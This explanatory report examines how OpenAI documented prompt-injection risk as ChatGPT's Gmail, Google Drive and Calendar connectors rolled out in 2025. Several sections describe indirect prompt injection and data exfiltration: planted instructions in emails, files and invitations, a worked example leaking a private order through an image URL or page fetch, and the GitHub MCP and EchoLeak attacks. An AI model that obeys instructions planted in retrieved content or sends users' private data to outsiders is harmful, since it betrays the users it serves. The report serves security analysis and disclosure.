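# What OpenAI's Documentation Said About Prompt Injection When ChatGPT Connected to Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar in 2025

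## What are ChatGPT's connectors, and how can an email give the assistant instructions?

ChatGPT is OpenAI's AI assistant. Connectors let it read data in a user's accounts with other services, including Gmail, Google Drive (file storage) and Google Calendar. OpenAI released the Google connectors during 2025, first in deep research, a mode in which ChatGPT spends minutes consulting many sources and writes a cited report, and then in ordinary chat. In December 2025, OpenAI renamed connectors "apps".

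A connector lets people use their messages and files in ChatGPT without copying them into a chat, but it also gives ChatGPT text that neither the user nor OpenAI wrote. Security researchers use the term indirect prompt injection for an attack in which a third party plants instructions in content that an AI system reads while working for its user. If those instructions cause the system to pass private data to someone who should not have it, the transfer is called exfiltration. Researchers demonstrated both against ChatGPT's connectors in the year the connectors launched.

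OpenAI overwrites its help pages when it updates them, so a description of their wording holds only for the date of the copy it is based on. For some 2025 pages, that copy is a mirror on a third-party website, which is weaker evidence than OpenAI's own page.

### From the Connect button to the answer

One such mirror, from 6 December 2025, preserves OpenAI's general help page, *Connectors in ChatGPT*. To connect Gmail, a user opened ChatGPT's settings, selected Gmail and pressed Connect. The user then signed in on Google's own login page, granted permission and reviewed what ChatGPT would be able to see.

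For Google accounts, that permission uses OAuth 2.0, a standard that gives one company's software limited access to an account at another company. According to Google's documentation for developers, the software asks Google's authorization server for access and names one or more scopes, meaning the kinds of data and operations it wants. The user logs in and sees a consent screen. If the user agrees, the server issues an access token, a string of characters that the software attaches to its later requests. The token works only for its scopes, so a token for Google Calendar does not give access to Google Contacts. Access tokens expire, but software that needs longer access can obtain a refresh token and exchange it for new access tokens.

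An app that reads whole messages across a mailbox needs a permission, or scope, at least as broad as the one Google describes as "View your email messages and settings." Google classifies this scope as restricted, so apps that use it face stricter verification, and those that keep the data on servers also need a security assessment. None of the Gmail scopes Google lists distinguishes between mail from people the user knows and mail from strangers.

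With OAuth, Google does not share the account password with the app, and the user can withdraw access at any time, though Google warns that a linked app may already have copied data to servers that Google cannot protect. OpenAI adds in its questions and answers on Google data (copy of 28 August 2026) that an individual connection can access only what the connected account can access. OAuth controls which data a company may read, but not how a language model responds to the words in a message. An indirect prompt injection does not require a stolen token, and every request to Gmail falls within the permission that the user gave.

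Once the account is connected, the user asks a question and ChatGPT turns it into a search. In OpenAI's example on the December 2025 page, a user asks where they handled file uploads, and ChatGPT might search GitHub, a site where programmers store code, for "file upload handler backend", then try a few variants if needed. If the user has switched on Memory, which keeps facts about them between chats, ChatGPT may add details from it to the query. For Gmail, the query might contain an airline's name and a date. Gmail returns matching messages, ChatGPT adds their text to the model's input alongside the user's question, and the model generates an answer with citations that link to the originals.

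With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI introduced automatic use, which lets ChatGPT consult Gmail, Calendar and Contacts when they seem relevant, without the user choosing them. The December page explained how to turn this off. If it is left on, a user may ask a question without thinking of their inbox and still bring a stranger's email into the model's input.

### Chat, deep research, synced and custom connectors

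OpenAI offered connectors in four forms, which differed in how much outside text the model read and when. In chat, a connector ran a quick search for one question, while deep research went through many sources in a single run. OpenAI said deep research could use connectors to read and cite internal sources "alongside the web", a phrase the technology site Thurrott quoted at the June 2025 launch and that was still on the help page in December. One run could therefore mix a person's email with web pages that anyone might have published.

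A synced connector copied content into an index before anyone asked a question. OpenAI's *ChatGPT synced connectors*, in a mirror copy from 7 December 2025, says the first sync could take up to a few days for a large organisation and later updates appeared within minutes. When a user asked a question, ChatGPT sent the model the indexed passages that seemed most relevant. Of Gmail, Drive and Calendar, only Drive had a synced version, and only for organisations' accounts. A file with planted instructions could therefore sit in the index for weeks until somebody asked about its subject.

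Users and organisations build custom connectors themselves with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI systems to tools. OpenAI does not verify these connectors, as ITdaily's *ChatGPT gets new connectors for Google Drive, Dropbox, and SharePoint* pointed out. The user has to trust whoever built the connector as well as whoever wrote the content it retrieves.

### Why retrieved text can work as an instruction

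A language model generates text by continuing one long sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. OpenAI's standing instructions, the user's question and the email that Gmail returned are all in that sequence. Markers can show where each part begins, but the model learns in training how much weight to give them, and nothing in the mechanism prevents a sentence in the email from influencing the output as a sentence from the user does. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) says that models follow any instructions that reach them, whoever wrote them, because everything "gets glued together" before the model processes it.

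Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, although he does not claim to have discovered the flaw. He named it after SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which a visitor types part of a command into a form field and poorly written software runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never executes the data. Language models have no equivalent protection because they receive the request and the material to work on in the same form.

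*Not what you've signed up for*, by Kai Greshake and co-authors (2023), argued that the larger danger came from attackers who never touch the application, although most people had at first pictured the attacker as the person typing. Applications that fetch content for a model "blur the line between data and instructions", so an attacker can plant text where it is likely to be fetched. The paper showed that such attacks worked on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on code-completion tools, and that fetched text could affect whether and how an application called other services. This last result matters most for an assistant with several tools, because planted text can affect what the assistant does next as well as what it tells the user.

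OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, in a copy of 28 November 2026, instead classes the attack as social engineering and likens it to phishing, in which emails trick people into giving away passwords. The comparison with SQL injection suggests that engineers should fix the problem in the system around the model, whereas the comparison with phishing suggests that training can make the model harder to fool. OpenAI does train its models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones and to ignore attacks, but it also lists monitoring, link checks and restricted environments among its defences.

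In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, Willison (2025) argues that a filter that stops 99% of attacks still fails by the standards of application security, because attackers keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who sent a hundred emails would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. This figure only illustrates his point, since real attempts are not independent and a company that notices a flood of them can update its filters. Still, email costs almost nothing to send, and the recipient need not notice that anything arrived.

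Instructions can be "hidden" with little concealment. According to the December 2025 help page, connectors retrieved the text of files and could not yet analyse images. Text that a person would never notice on the screen can reach the model with the rest.

But planted text has no effect until a search retrieves it. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) focuses on this problem and criticises earlier experiments for showing what happens after retrieval without showing that ordinary questions would retrieve the text. This is a serious obstacle in a large Drive, where a planted file competes with thousands of others. It is a much smaller one in email, because a request to summarise today's messages retrieves whatever arrived today, and the attacker can choose when to send a message. The paper also cites a real case, EchoLeak, in which a single poisoned email could extract sensitive data from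 Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, without any direct interaction with the victim.

### The three conditions for a leak

An injected instruction can spoil a summary, but it can steal data only if the assistant has access to private data, reads text an outsider can write, and can send data out. Willison appears to have been the first to state these three conditions together, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a short post of 26 May 2025. It discussed an attack that Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner had found on GitHub's official MCP server, the software that connects AI systems to GitHub. An outsider could post a public comment, and an assistant that read it could open the owner's private projects and publish what it found. Willison called the combination the "lethal trifecta" and noted with some alarm that one product supplied all of it. His fuller essay followed on 16 June,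 the month OpenAI was extending connectors to more users.

The security researcher Joseph Thacker had already described these conditions in *PIPE* (2023), a primer for engineers. He counted prompt injection as a security risk only when there was both untrusted input and "impactful functionality". Under the second, he asked whether a feature handled user data and whether it could make outbound requests. Willison's version treats those two questions as separate conditions, which is more useful to a defender because removing any one condition stops the theft. He considers the ability to send data out the easiest to remove.

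Gmail meets the first two conditions by itself. A mailbox holds contracts, medical letters and password resets, and anyone who knows the address can send mail to it. Spam filters block some unwanted messages, but they are designed to catch junk and fraud aimed at people, and may miss a polite message that includes a paragraph meant for an AI assistant.

Calendars give an outsider less room to plant instructions, but still enough. Many people can write the title and description of an invitation and send it, and depending on the recipient's settings, it may show up on the calendar before the recipient responds. Calendars also hold private information, such as where someone will be and whom they are meeting. *Connectors*, from the design reference Shape of AI, lists invitations alongside emails and documents as places where malicious instructions can appear.

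Planting instructions in Google Drive takes more effort than emailing them, because somebody must share the file with the user or persuade the user to save it there. Neither is unusual, since people upload CVs, invoices and reports from strangers as part of their jobs. OpenAI stressed in December 2025 that synced connectors respected existing file permissions, which stops one employee from reading another's files through ChatGPT. Those permissions don't block a planted file, because the victim is allowed to open it.

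The third condition, a way for private data to leave, did not have to come from the connectors. Carnegie Mellon University's *Use ChatGPT Edu Connectors*, in a copy from March 2026, tells staff and students that connectors cannot create a Google Doc or compose an email in Gmail, which rules out the simplest theft, in which the assistant forwards the mail itself. But ChatGPT could also search the web, and the December 2025 page told users that information from connectors could "inform search queries" when it did. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* still included that point on 23 October 2026. Private text could therefore, by design, influence requests that left OpenAI's systems, although a search provider is not an attacker and improving a query is a legitimate use.

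Willison says his framework covers only data theft. If an assistant can delete files or change appointments, an outsider's text may be enough to cause damage, even if the assistant sends nothing to anyone. This limit became more relevant to ChatGPT as OpenAI let connectors change data as well as read it.

### Client-side and server-side exfiltration

Data can leave through the user's own device or through OpenAI's servers. Suppose a bakery sends Ana a newsletter. As a prank, an employee has hidden a request in it for the assistant to find out what cake Ana ordered from a rival shop. When Ana asks ChatGPT to summarise the week's mail, Gmail returns both the newsletter and the rival shop's confirmation of her lemon cake order.

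In the client-side version, ChatGPT's answer includes a small picture whose web address leads to the bakery's server and contains the word "lemon". Ana's browser requests the picture to display it, and the server logs the address. The prankster then reads "lemon" in the log. Ana sees a summary with a logo. This is a zero-click attack because she hasn't clicked anything. A link would work too, but only if she clicked it.

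In the server-side version, ChatGPT opens a page on the bakery's website while it prepares the summary, and the page's address contains "lemon". The request goes directly from OpenAI's servers to the bakery's. A tool that fetches pages can both bring in hostile instructions and send data out through the addresses it requests, as Willison has pointed out about the web tool in Anthropic's assistant, Claude.

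A company can guard against the picture by stopping its app from displaying outside images or allowing them only from approved sites, although Willison warns that an overly generous list of approved sites undid this protection in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Ana's employer might also spot the odd request for the picture in its own network logs. It can't see traffic between OpenAI's servers and the bakery's, so it is up to OpenAI to detect and block a request sent that way.

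## What did OpenAI's release notes say as the connectors shipped?

OpenAI keeps three changelogs for ChatGPT, and connectors appear in all of them. The *ChatGPT release notes* (copy of 31 October 2026) are the general series and have the most information on the personal paid plans, Plus and Pro. The *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (copy of 27 October 2026) are for large organisations and universities. The *ChatGPT Business* release notes (copy of 23 June 2026) cover the plan for teams, which OpenAI called Team until 29 August 2025.

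In the connector entries from May to October 2025, OpenAI didn't mention prompt injection, hidden instructions or data leaks. The significance of that omission depends on whether OpenAI later edited the entries and whether it used release notes for such warnings at all.

### From code repositories to the inbox

In May 2024, OpenAI let ChatGPT users upload files directly from Google Drive, but the user picked each file. With a connector, ChatGPT searches Drive itself.

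OpenAI's release notes announced the first connector of 2025, GitHub for deep research, on 8 May. SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's file stores, followed on 12 May and Dropbox on 15 May. Each short entry named the source, listed the plans that had it and the regions that did not, and linked to a help page.

Team customers seem to have had a Google Drive connector before any of these. On 4 June, OpenAI listed "expanded model support" for Team under the synced Drive connector, adding two newer models to GPT-4o, which suggests Team already had a version. But neither the Business notes nor the Enterprise and Edu notes contain an entry for one between January and May 2025, so they don't show what OpenAI told those first customers.

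The largest release came on 4 June. OpenAI made eleven connectors available in deep research: Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Drive, Outlook, SharePoint, Dropbox, Box, Microsoft Teams, GitHub, HubSpot (customer records) and Linear (software tasks). Organisations could also search four file storage services in chat, and they got a synced Drive connector and custom connectors for deep research. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI gives ChatGPT access to cloud-based documents and third-party research tools* (2025) presented the release as new capabilities for business users, although Plus and Pro users also got the deep research connectors.

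Gmail and Google Calendar first appear here in a list of workplace tools. OpenAI did not distinguish them from the other tools, although strangers can send email to a user's inbox.

Ordinary chat then gained, in stages, the connectors that deep research already had. Pro users could search Drive and other file stores in chat from 24 June, according to LatestLY's *OpenAI ChatGPT Connectors Update* (2025), which cited an OpenAI post on X. OpenAI added more sources on 24 July and 11 August. It demonstrated Gmail and Google Calendar in its GPT-5 livestream on 7 August, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT is inside your Gmail inbox and reviewing your calendar*, but that day's GPT-5 entry in the general release notes does not mention them. The release notes announced them for Pro users on 12 August, and organisations had to wait until the end of the month.

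The table lists the release note entries. An asterisk marks a plan for which OpenAI excluded users in the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and the UK.

| Date (2025) | Plan | Source | Mode | Default stated | Risk stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Team, Plus*, Pro* | GitHub | Deep research | None | None |
| 12 May | Team, Plus*, Pro* | SharePoint, OneDrive | Deep research | None | None |
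| 15 May | Team, Plus*, Pro* | Dropbox | Deep research | None | None |
| 4 June | Plus*, Pro*, Team, Enterprise, Edu | Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Drive and eight others | Deep research | None | None |
| 4 June | Team, Enterprise, Edu | Google Drive, SharePoint, Dropbox, Box | Chat | Off for Enterprise and Edu | None |
| 4 June | Team, Enterprise, Edu | Google Drive | Synced | None | None |
| 4 June | Pro, Team, Enterprise, Edu | Custom connectors | Deep research | None | None |
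| 24 June | Pro* | Google Drive (synced and non-synced), Dropbox, Box, SharePoint, OneDrive | Chat | None | None |
| 24 July | Pro*, Team, Enterprise, Edu | Canva, Notion | Chat and deep research | None | None |
| 24 July | Pro*, Team, Enterprise, Edu | HubSpot, custom connectors | Chat | None | None |
| 11 August | Plus* | Box, Canva, Dropbox, HubSpot, Notion, SharePoint, Microsoft Teams | Chat | User must connect | None |
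| 11 August | Pro* | Microsoft Teams, GitHub | Chat | User must connect | None |
| 11 August | Team, Enterprise, Edu | Microsoft Teams, Outlook email and calendar (Team also GitHub) | Chat | Off for Enterprise and Edu | None |
| 12 August | Pro | Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Contacts | Chat, automatic use | User must connect, then automatic | None |
| 13 August | Plus | Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Contacts | Chat | None | None |
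| 25 August | Team | Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Contacts | Chat, automatic use | Automatic once enabled | None |
| 28 August | Enterprise, Edu | Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Contacts | Chat, automatic use | Automatic once enabled | None |

### Faster answers and fewer clicks

The entries repeatedly describe two benefits. OpenAI promised that deep research would give long, cited answers that draw on a company's own tools, and one bullet on 4 June reads "Combines internal + web sources for synthesis". In chat, users would not have to select Gmail, Calendar and Contacts each time. OpenAI wrote on 12 August that once a user had enabled them, ChatGPT would "automatically reference them when relevant".

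Both benefits also increase exposure to planted text, and automatic use removes a chance for the user to notice that ChatGPT is about to open the inbox.

According to the 12 August entry, users still had to enable each connector separately for deep research and select it every time they started a request. OpenAI gave no reason for keeping this manual step there while dropping it in everyday chat. People who had already enabled Gmail for deep research could "now also use them in chat", but it is unclear whether ChatGPT began using Gmail automatically for them without another click. The entry explains how to switch the connectors on but not how to stop ChatGPT from consulting them automatically.

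For custom connectors, the 4 June bullets cover the need for a remote server, the restriction to deep research and who would see the connector in their list. They omit that OpenAI does not verify these connectors, which ITdaily told its readers. On 17 October OpenAI released a beta that let custom connectors in organisations' workspaces change data as well as read it, and again described the benefits and the administrators' role without naming a danger. Three weeks later OpenAI let Enterprise and Edu administrators turn each action on or off, with new actions off until somebody approved them. That was a real safeguard, but OpenAI presented it as "finer control" and did not describe what might go wrong without it.

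The reassurance OpenAI did offer was mostly about permissions. *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT record mode and custom connectors for businesses* reported in June that connectors kept "existing user-level permissions". BGR's *ChatGPT Just Got A Lot More Personal, But Not For Everyone* also said that ChatGPT would use only data the user was authorised to see.

OpenAI published its fullest announcement, *More ways to work with your team and tools in ChatGPT* (2025), on 25 September. The company declared connectors generally available, meaning out of beta, and repeated the point about permissions. It added that it encrypts data in transit and at rest and does not train on business customers' content by default. These assurances address colleagues who snoop, eavesdroppers on the network and the use of company data to build models, but they don't stop an email that carries instructions for the assistant.

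Such an email matters when ChatGPT reads messages from people outside the company, and OpenAI encouraged this in the same post with a sample request to review recent emails with a customer before a call. OpenAI also announced that ChatGPT had become better at deciding for itself whether to use a connector, search the web or rely on its training. The post's long passage on keeping company data secure covers certifications, role-based access, single sign-on and a list of approved network addresses, but it does not mention prompt injection.

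### Europe and the default settings

For most of the rollout, Plus and Pro users in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK could not use connectors. OpenAI repeated the exclusion in its release notes and in a post on X quoted by BGR, and gave no reason in either place. It lifted the exclusion for GitHub on 15 May, a week after imposing it, and did not explain that change either.

This probably wasn't a security precaution, because Team customers in the same countries had the same connectors from the first day and were equally vulnerable to a planted document. According to the general release notes, OpenAI also withheld screen sharing in voice chats from EU users in December 2024 and kept a memory feature off by default in Europe in May 2025. Privacy law for consumer accounts is a plausible reason for all three decisions, but that is a guess.

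The August entries are also hard to reconcile. On 11 August OpenAI wrote that connectors for Plus and Pro "are not available in EEA, Switzerland, and the UK". On 12 and 13 August it announced Gmail, Calendar and Contacts for Pro and then Plus users "globally". In the May entries "globally" had included Europe, since OpenAI contrasted it with the countries it left out. If it meant the same in August, Europeans on personal plans could connect Gmail before Dropbox. TechRadar's *Bad news slackers* warned in August that millions of people would not be able to use connectors, so at least some of the restrictions were still in force.

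Defaults differed by type of organisation. Enterprise and Edu administrators had to switch connectors on, which gave them an occasion to ask about the risks. OpenAI did not state this requirement in its Business notes for the Gmail release of 25 August. By 13 October it was describing the new Slack connector as on by default for Business customers, and on 27 October it described Business connectors generally the same way. Each person still had to sign in to connect a mailbox, but a Business administrator who left the default in place left that choice to the staff.

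### Signs of later editing

OpenAI has updated old release notes. Its 3 November 2025 note on a promotion in India includes an update saying that the offer ended in January 2026. OpenAI could therefore have added or removed a warning between 2025 and the 2026 copies, and checking this requires older copies.

The earliest copy is a mirror on devicebase, a German device-information site. The mirror, *Connectors in beta for deep research (Plus, Pro, Team, Enterprise, Edu)* (2025), was stored on 8 July 2025, about five weeks after the entry it reproduces. Apart from one missing "Learn more" line, its text matches what OpenAI had online in October 2026. A second devicebase mirror, *Introducing ChatGPT Go* (2025), was stored on 7 November 2025 and contains the Gmail entries of 12 and 13 August. These also match OpenAI's October 2026 text except for the "Learn more" lines.

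A repost of the 12 August entry on the timeline site Time.Graphics (2025), stored on 4 November, still has its "Learn more" line, so devicebase probably dropped those lines rather than OpenAI adding them later. Neowin's *ChatGPT now integrates with Google Apps, Microsoft Teams, Dropbox, and more*, written the day after the Gmail announcement, gives the same lists of sources and plans as the August notes.

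This is good evidence that OpenAI did not remove a warning from the June and August entries after those dates or rewrite them to look better. The evidence is weaker for the first days after publication, because the mirrors could have missed an edit then and Neowin's lists would not show a deleted warning. The 2026 copies are the only evidence for the wording of the May, 24 June and 24 July entries.

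### Warnings about other features

OpenAI's release notes are short and promotional, but they did include caveats, so the format alone may not explain a missing warning. In June 2025 they listed "known limitations" for an improved web search, which could give overlong answers and make mistakes, and for a voice upgrade, which sometimes produced sounds resembling adverts or background music. These caveats described quality problems that users would soon notice anyway.

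In December 2024 OpenAI let people run Python code inside canvas, ChatGPT's editing panel. The release notes for Enterprise and Edu customers said that such code "can make external network requests", that administrators could disable it and that it was off by default for Enterprise accounts. This put a security-relevant fact next to the relevant setting. The general release notes announced the feature the same day without that sentence.

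The other entry, from 16 April 2025, concerns memory. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT could use what it remembered about a user "to inform search queries" sent to outside search providers. By December, OpenAI had disclosed on its help page that connector data could influence searches in the same way, but the connector entries in the release notes don't mention this. A user who read only the release notes would not have learned that the contents of an email could be sent out in a search query.

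ChatGPT agent is the most useful comparison because it also used connectors. OpenAI launched it on 17 July 2025 as a mode that browses websites and carries out tasks on its own computer. The first example in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) was a request to look at the user's calendar and prepare a briefing on client meetings.

Process Excellence Network quotes OpenAI's post as saying that the agent "introduces new risks" because it could work directly with a user's data, including information from connectors. Enterprise AI World's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT agent Bringing Agentic Capabilities to the Masses* quotes another passage, in which OpenAI called prompt injection "a risk for agentic systems generally". But when the agent reached Enterprise and Edu customers on 8 August, the release note described its access to email and document stores, said it worked while "keeping you in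 control" and mentioned no risks.

OpenAI put the warning about the agent in its announcement but not in the changelog, so the lack of a warning in a release note is weak evidence that the company saw no danger. But the main announcement for the connectors had no warning either. Deep research opened web pages while it worked through a user's mail, and OpenAI had explicitly included connectors in the July risk passage, though it could have argued that connectors in chat mostly read while the agent acted on websites. OpenAI did not repeat the warning in the Gmail entry for Pro users, less than four weeks after that passage, or in the September post, ten weeks after it.

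## What did the 2025 help pages tell users and administrators?

OpenAI's release notes on connectors were short and linked to its help centre, so a warning missing from a note could still have appeared there. Three of the help pages survive in mirror copies from 6 and 7 December 2025: the general page, *Connectors in ChatGPT*; the page on synced connectors; and OpenAI's *Developer mode, apps and full MCP connectors in ChatGPT [beta]*, which covers custom connectors. In these copies, OpenAI warned of prompt injection only on the custom connectors page, and only in relation to servers that customers choose to connect.

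The other relevant pages are available only in copies from 2026. They are OpenAI's *Admin Controls, Security, and Compliance in apps (Enterprise, Edu, and Business)*, in a mirror copy from April; its help page *Deep research*, from June; and its *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ*, from November. All three call connectors "apps", so OpenAI almost certainly edited them after it changed the name on 17 December 2025. Some of their text may be older, but these copies can't show what a user read in August 2025.

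### Automatic use and how to turn it off

In the December copy of the general page, OpenAI explained that users could stop ChatGPT from consulting Gmail, Calendar and Contacts automatically by deselecting "Use automatically in chat" in the connector settings. It presented the setting as a convenience and did not say why anyone might want to turn it off.

Users could also check whether automatic use was on by selecting "Use connectors" in a chat, where the label AUTO meant that ChatGPT could consult these sources by itself. But automatic use had made that menu unnecessary for Gmail, so a person who had forgotten that their inbox was connected was unlikely to open it and see the label.

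A month before automatic use arrived in August, OpenAI had treated something similar as a fault. On 16 July it posted a notice on its status page, *Connectors are automatically enabled in ChatGPT* (2025), and marked it as resolved after about an hour and a half. OpenAI did not state which connectors had been enabled, or whether ChatGPT read anything as a result. The August feature differed in at least one respect, because it applied only to accounts that users had chosen to connect.

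ChatGPT could also consult Google Drive unprompted. OpenAI's general page said that automatic use was limited to the three Google connectors, yet earlier on the same page it said that ChatGPT decides when to search the index of a synced connector. OpenAI described no equivalent setting to turn this off. On the page about synced connectors, it suggested adding a phrase such as "don't search internally" to a question. Unlike a setting, the phrase works only if the user remembers it every time and ChatGPT follows it. Users could also disconnect Drive altogether.

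Pulse, a feature on Pro users' phones, could read Gmail and Calendar in the background and offer suggestions without being asked, such as restaurants in a city the user was about to visit. OpenAI kept this background reading off until the user turned on "Allow proactive activity", a more cautious default than the one it chose for chat. It didn't explain why unprompted reading needed a separate decision in Pulse but not in chat.

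### Permissions, training and memory

For many companies, the first worry about connectors was that employees might see each other's files. In Marketing AI Institute's *ChatGPT Now Connects to Your Business Tools*, published after the June launch, the institute's chief executive, Paul Roetzer, recalls telling his team, "Do not connect this to anything". He wondered what would stop someone from asking ChatGPT for every employee's salary.

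OpenAI wrote on its page about synced connectors that users could find only content they could already open in the original service. For each file, OpenAI either records whether a user has access or copies the file's sharing settings and works out who belongs to which group. Two employees can therefore get different answers to the same question. This assurance probably dates from the first months of the rollout, because it refers to "Team and Enterprise plans" and OpenAI renamed the Team plan in August.

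These checks would stop Roetzer's curious colleague, but not an instruction planted in a file that the head of human resources may open.

TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Business Features Now Include Gmail/Outlook Connectors* reported a broader assurance, that connectors would keep enterprise data within the Team and Enterprise plans. TechRepublic was paraphrasing, and OpenAI may have meant only that it would not train models on the data. Read literally, the assurance is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT may use connector data in web searches.

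From the start, OpenAI had different training policies for organisations and individuals. Thurrott reported in June that OpenAI did not train its models on connector data from Team, Enterprise and Edu customers, but that the setting "Improve the model for everyone" was on by default for Free, Plus and Pro users. ITdaily quoted only the part about organisations. In the December copy, OpenAI still said that it might train on connector data from personal accounts if the setting was on. OpenAI's *Data Controls FAQ*, in a mirror copy from 7 December, explains how to keep chats out of training.

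At least by November 2026, OpenAI had a separate rule for Google data. Its Google FAQ from that month says that OpenAI does not train its general models directly on data from connected Google services, even if the user has left the setting on. The exceptions are conversations that users submit as feedback, text they paste or upload themselves, and anything ChatGPT includes in its response. The exception for responses is broad. If a Plus user asks for a summary of a doctor's letter, OpenAI won't train on the letter as Gmail returned it, but it may train on the summary unless the user has turned the setting off.

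The December page was inconsistent about training. In the passage about Pulse, OpenAI promised not to train on Gmail and Calendar content. Further down, in the general answer on training, it said it might train on connector data from personal accounts and made no exception for Google. The rule in the later FAQ could explain the difference, but a reader of the general answer would not have known about it.

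OpenAI's *适用于 ChatGPT 的 Google 应用*, an October 2026 Chinese copy of the Google FAQ, mixes translated passages that appear to be older with newer ones still in English. In the Chinese text, OpenAI says that ChatGPT may create an indexed copy of content from Google services, including Gmail, and that OpenAI deletes this copy within 30 days of the user disconnecting. But the December 2025 help page lists no synced version of Gmail, so the Chinese text may not describe the 2025 product.

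OpenAI also told users in December that, with Memory on, ChatGPT might remember relevant information it had found through connectors. On the same page, OpenAI said ChatGPT might use memories to improve the queries it sends to connected services. Together these statements mean that a detail from an email could appear weeks later in a query to a different company, although OpenAI did not say this directly. Disconnecting Gmail might not prevent this, since by November 2026 OpenAI was telling users that disconnecting a Google service does not automatically delete saved memories or existing chats.

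### Web searches as a way out

In the last sentence of an answer about how ChatGPT uses connected information, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT could use what it found through connectors to inform its web searches. This is the statement most relevant to data leaks. OpenAI described no setting that would prevent such use while leaving both connectors and web search on.

Suppose Omar has accepted a new job and told nobody, and the offer letter is in his Gmail. He asks ChatGPT to find him a flat near his new office. ChatGPT reads the employer's address in the letter and searches the web for flats nearby. The search provider now has a query that points to Omar's new employer, although he never typed its name. He probably wanted ChatGPT to do this, and nobody attacked him, but information from a private letter has gone to an outside company.

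An attacker could try to misuse the same step by planting an instruction that might lead ChatGPT to look something up and include a private detail in the request. The search query alone would not deliver that detail to the attacker, because it goes to the search provider. The attacker would also need ChatGPT to open a page on a website they control, or query a tool they run, so that the detail arrives with the request. OpenAI's statement therefore described only the first part of this route, but it confirmed that ChatGPT could include mailbox contents in what it sent to the web.

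OpenAI had recognised the second part before it released any of these connectors. Its *Deep research system card*, from February 2025, listed several defences against prompt injection, including a measure that stopped deep research from constructing and opening arbitrary web addresses. Such a defence makes the route much narrower, which is a reason not to read the help page as an admission that anyone could extract a whole mailbox through a search.

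A security researcher argued in Embrace The Red's 2025 post *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data* that all the tools in a deep research run share one trust boundary, so ChatGPT can pass data from one source to another. The researcher pointed out that a side panel showed users which tools ChatGPT was calling and roughly what it was sending them. An attentive user might notice a strange query there, but ChatGPT may already have sent it.

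Deep research also normally had web access. In the June 2026 copy of its help page, OpenAI says that deep research can use the public web and uploaded files by default, and that users can add connectors. The phrase "alongside the web", which OpenAI used in June and December 2025, suggests the same was true then. By August 2026, OpenAI had qualified its statement about searches by adding that some connected sources restrict external web access.

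### What the general page left out

In the early December copies of the general page and the page about synced connectors, OpenAI did not use the term "prompt injection" or mention hidden instructions in emails or files, or the possibility that data might reach an outsider. OpenAI had published its explainer on prompt injection on 7 November, and there it linked the problem to assistants that can access a user's data in other apps.

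The wording between June and November is less certain because no full copy of the general page from those months is available. The best substitute is TechBriefly's *How to use ChatGPT 5 connectors* (2025), a guide from 22 September. It follows the structure of the help page and has nearly the same sample questions about Google Drive and Box, so it was very probably based on OpenAI's text. The guide repeats a caution about custom connectors but includes nothing about prompt injection, and the same was true of ITdaily's coverage in June. If OpenAI had included a second caution, at least one of them would probably have repeated it.

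That is indirect evidence, and short guides leave things out. OpenAI could also have added a warning and removed it before December. During that period it did remove another caution, about custom connectors, which was gone from the general page by 6 December.

### Custom connectors and OpenAI's own

In September, TechBriefly cautioned that OpenAI did not verify custom connectors and that people should use them only if they trusted the underlying application. The same guide said that Plus users could not add custom connectors at the time. By December, OpenAI had extended the feature to Plus users, and the caution no longer appeared on the general page. OpenAI instead referred readers to a separate help article and to its technical documentation.

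The separate article was probably the one on developer mode, the setting that lets people create and test custom connectors. In the December copy, OpenAI warned that untrusted MCP servers "may increase exposure to security risks (including prompt injection)". It told organisations they were responsible for checking a server before making it available to staff. OpenAI wrote the article mainly for organisations and included some advice for Pro users, but did not mention Plus users, who by then could also add custom connectors.

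OpenAI used stronger language for developers. In a 2026 copy of *ChatGPT Developer mode*, it calls the mode "powerful but dangerous" and tells developers to watch for prompt injections and for servers that try to steal information.

The table compares the two kinds of connector on the help pages of early December 2025.

| | OpenAI's own connectors | Custom connectors |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the software | OpenAI | The customer |
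| Can change data | No, search only | Yes for Business, Enterprise and Edu; read-only for Pro |
| Safeguard before a change | Not needed | ChatGPT asks the user to confirm |
| Who switches them on | Nobody on Business (on by default); an administrator on Enterprise and Edu | An administrator or authorised developer creates them, and an administrator publishes them |
| Warning about prompt injection | None on the general or synced pages | Yes |

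It made sense to treat custom connectors differently from OpenAI's own. OpenAI had not inspected the custom servers, and their operators could change what the servers did. Custom connectors could also alter or delete records, whereas OpenAI's own could only search. OpenAI said that it tested and monitored connectors and reviewed those in its approved list before release.

But OpenAI's warning is about the server, and the content that passes through a server can be dangerous too. The GitHub attack that Willison wrote about in May 2025 went through GitHub's official server, and the hostile text was in a public issue, a report that anyone can file on a project. Advice to connect only trusted servers would not have prevented it. Similarly, Gmail users have good reason to trust Google to run the service, but they can't trust everyone who emails them.

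The confirmation step has a related weakness. ChatGPT asked for approval before it changed something through a custom connector, but not before it searched, and whoever runs the server receives the text of the search. OpenAI told organisations that ChatGPT could use several connectors for a single request, such as retrieving internal data and then creating a ticket from it. ChatGPT could therefore also take a phrase from an email and use it to search a custom server. OpenAI did limit deep research to reading through custom connectors, and ChatGPT agent could not use them at all.

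### Defaults, roles and logs for administrators

In December OpenAI told Business customers that connectors were on by default and that their administrators could disable each one. Enterprise and Edu administrators had to switch connectors on. The release notes had said so in June, and the April 2026 copy of the administrators' page still gave this rule. OpenAI later relaxed it, and an August 2026 copy of its *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* says that new Enterprise and Edu workspaces start with a selected set on.

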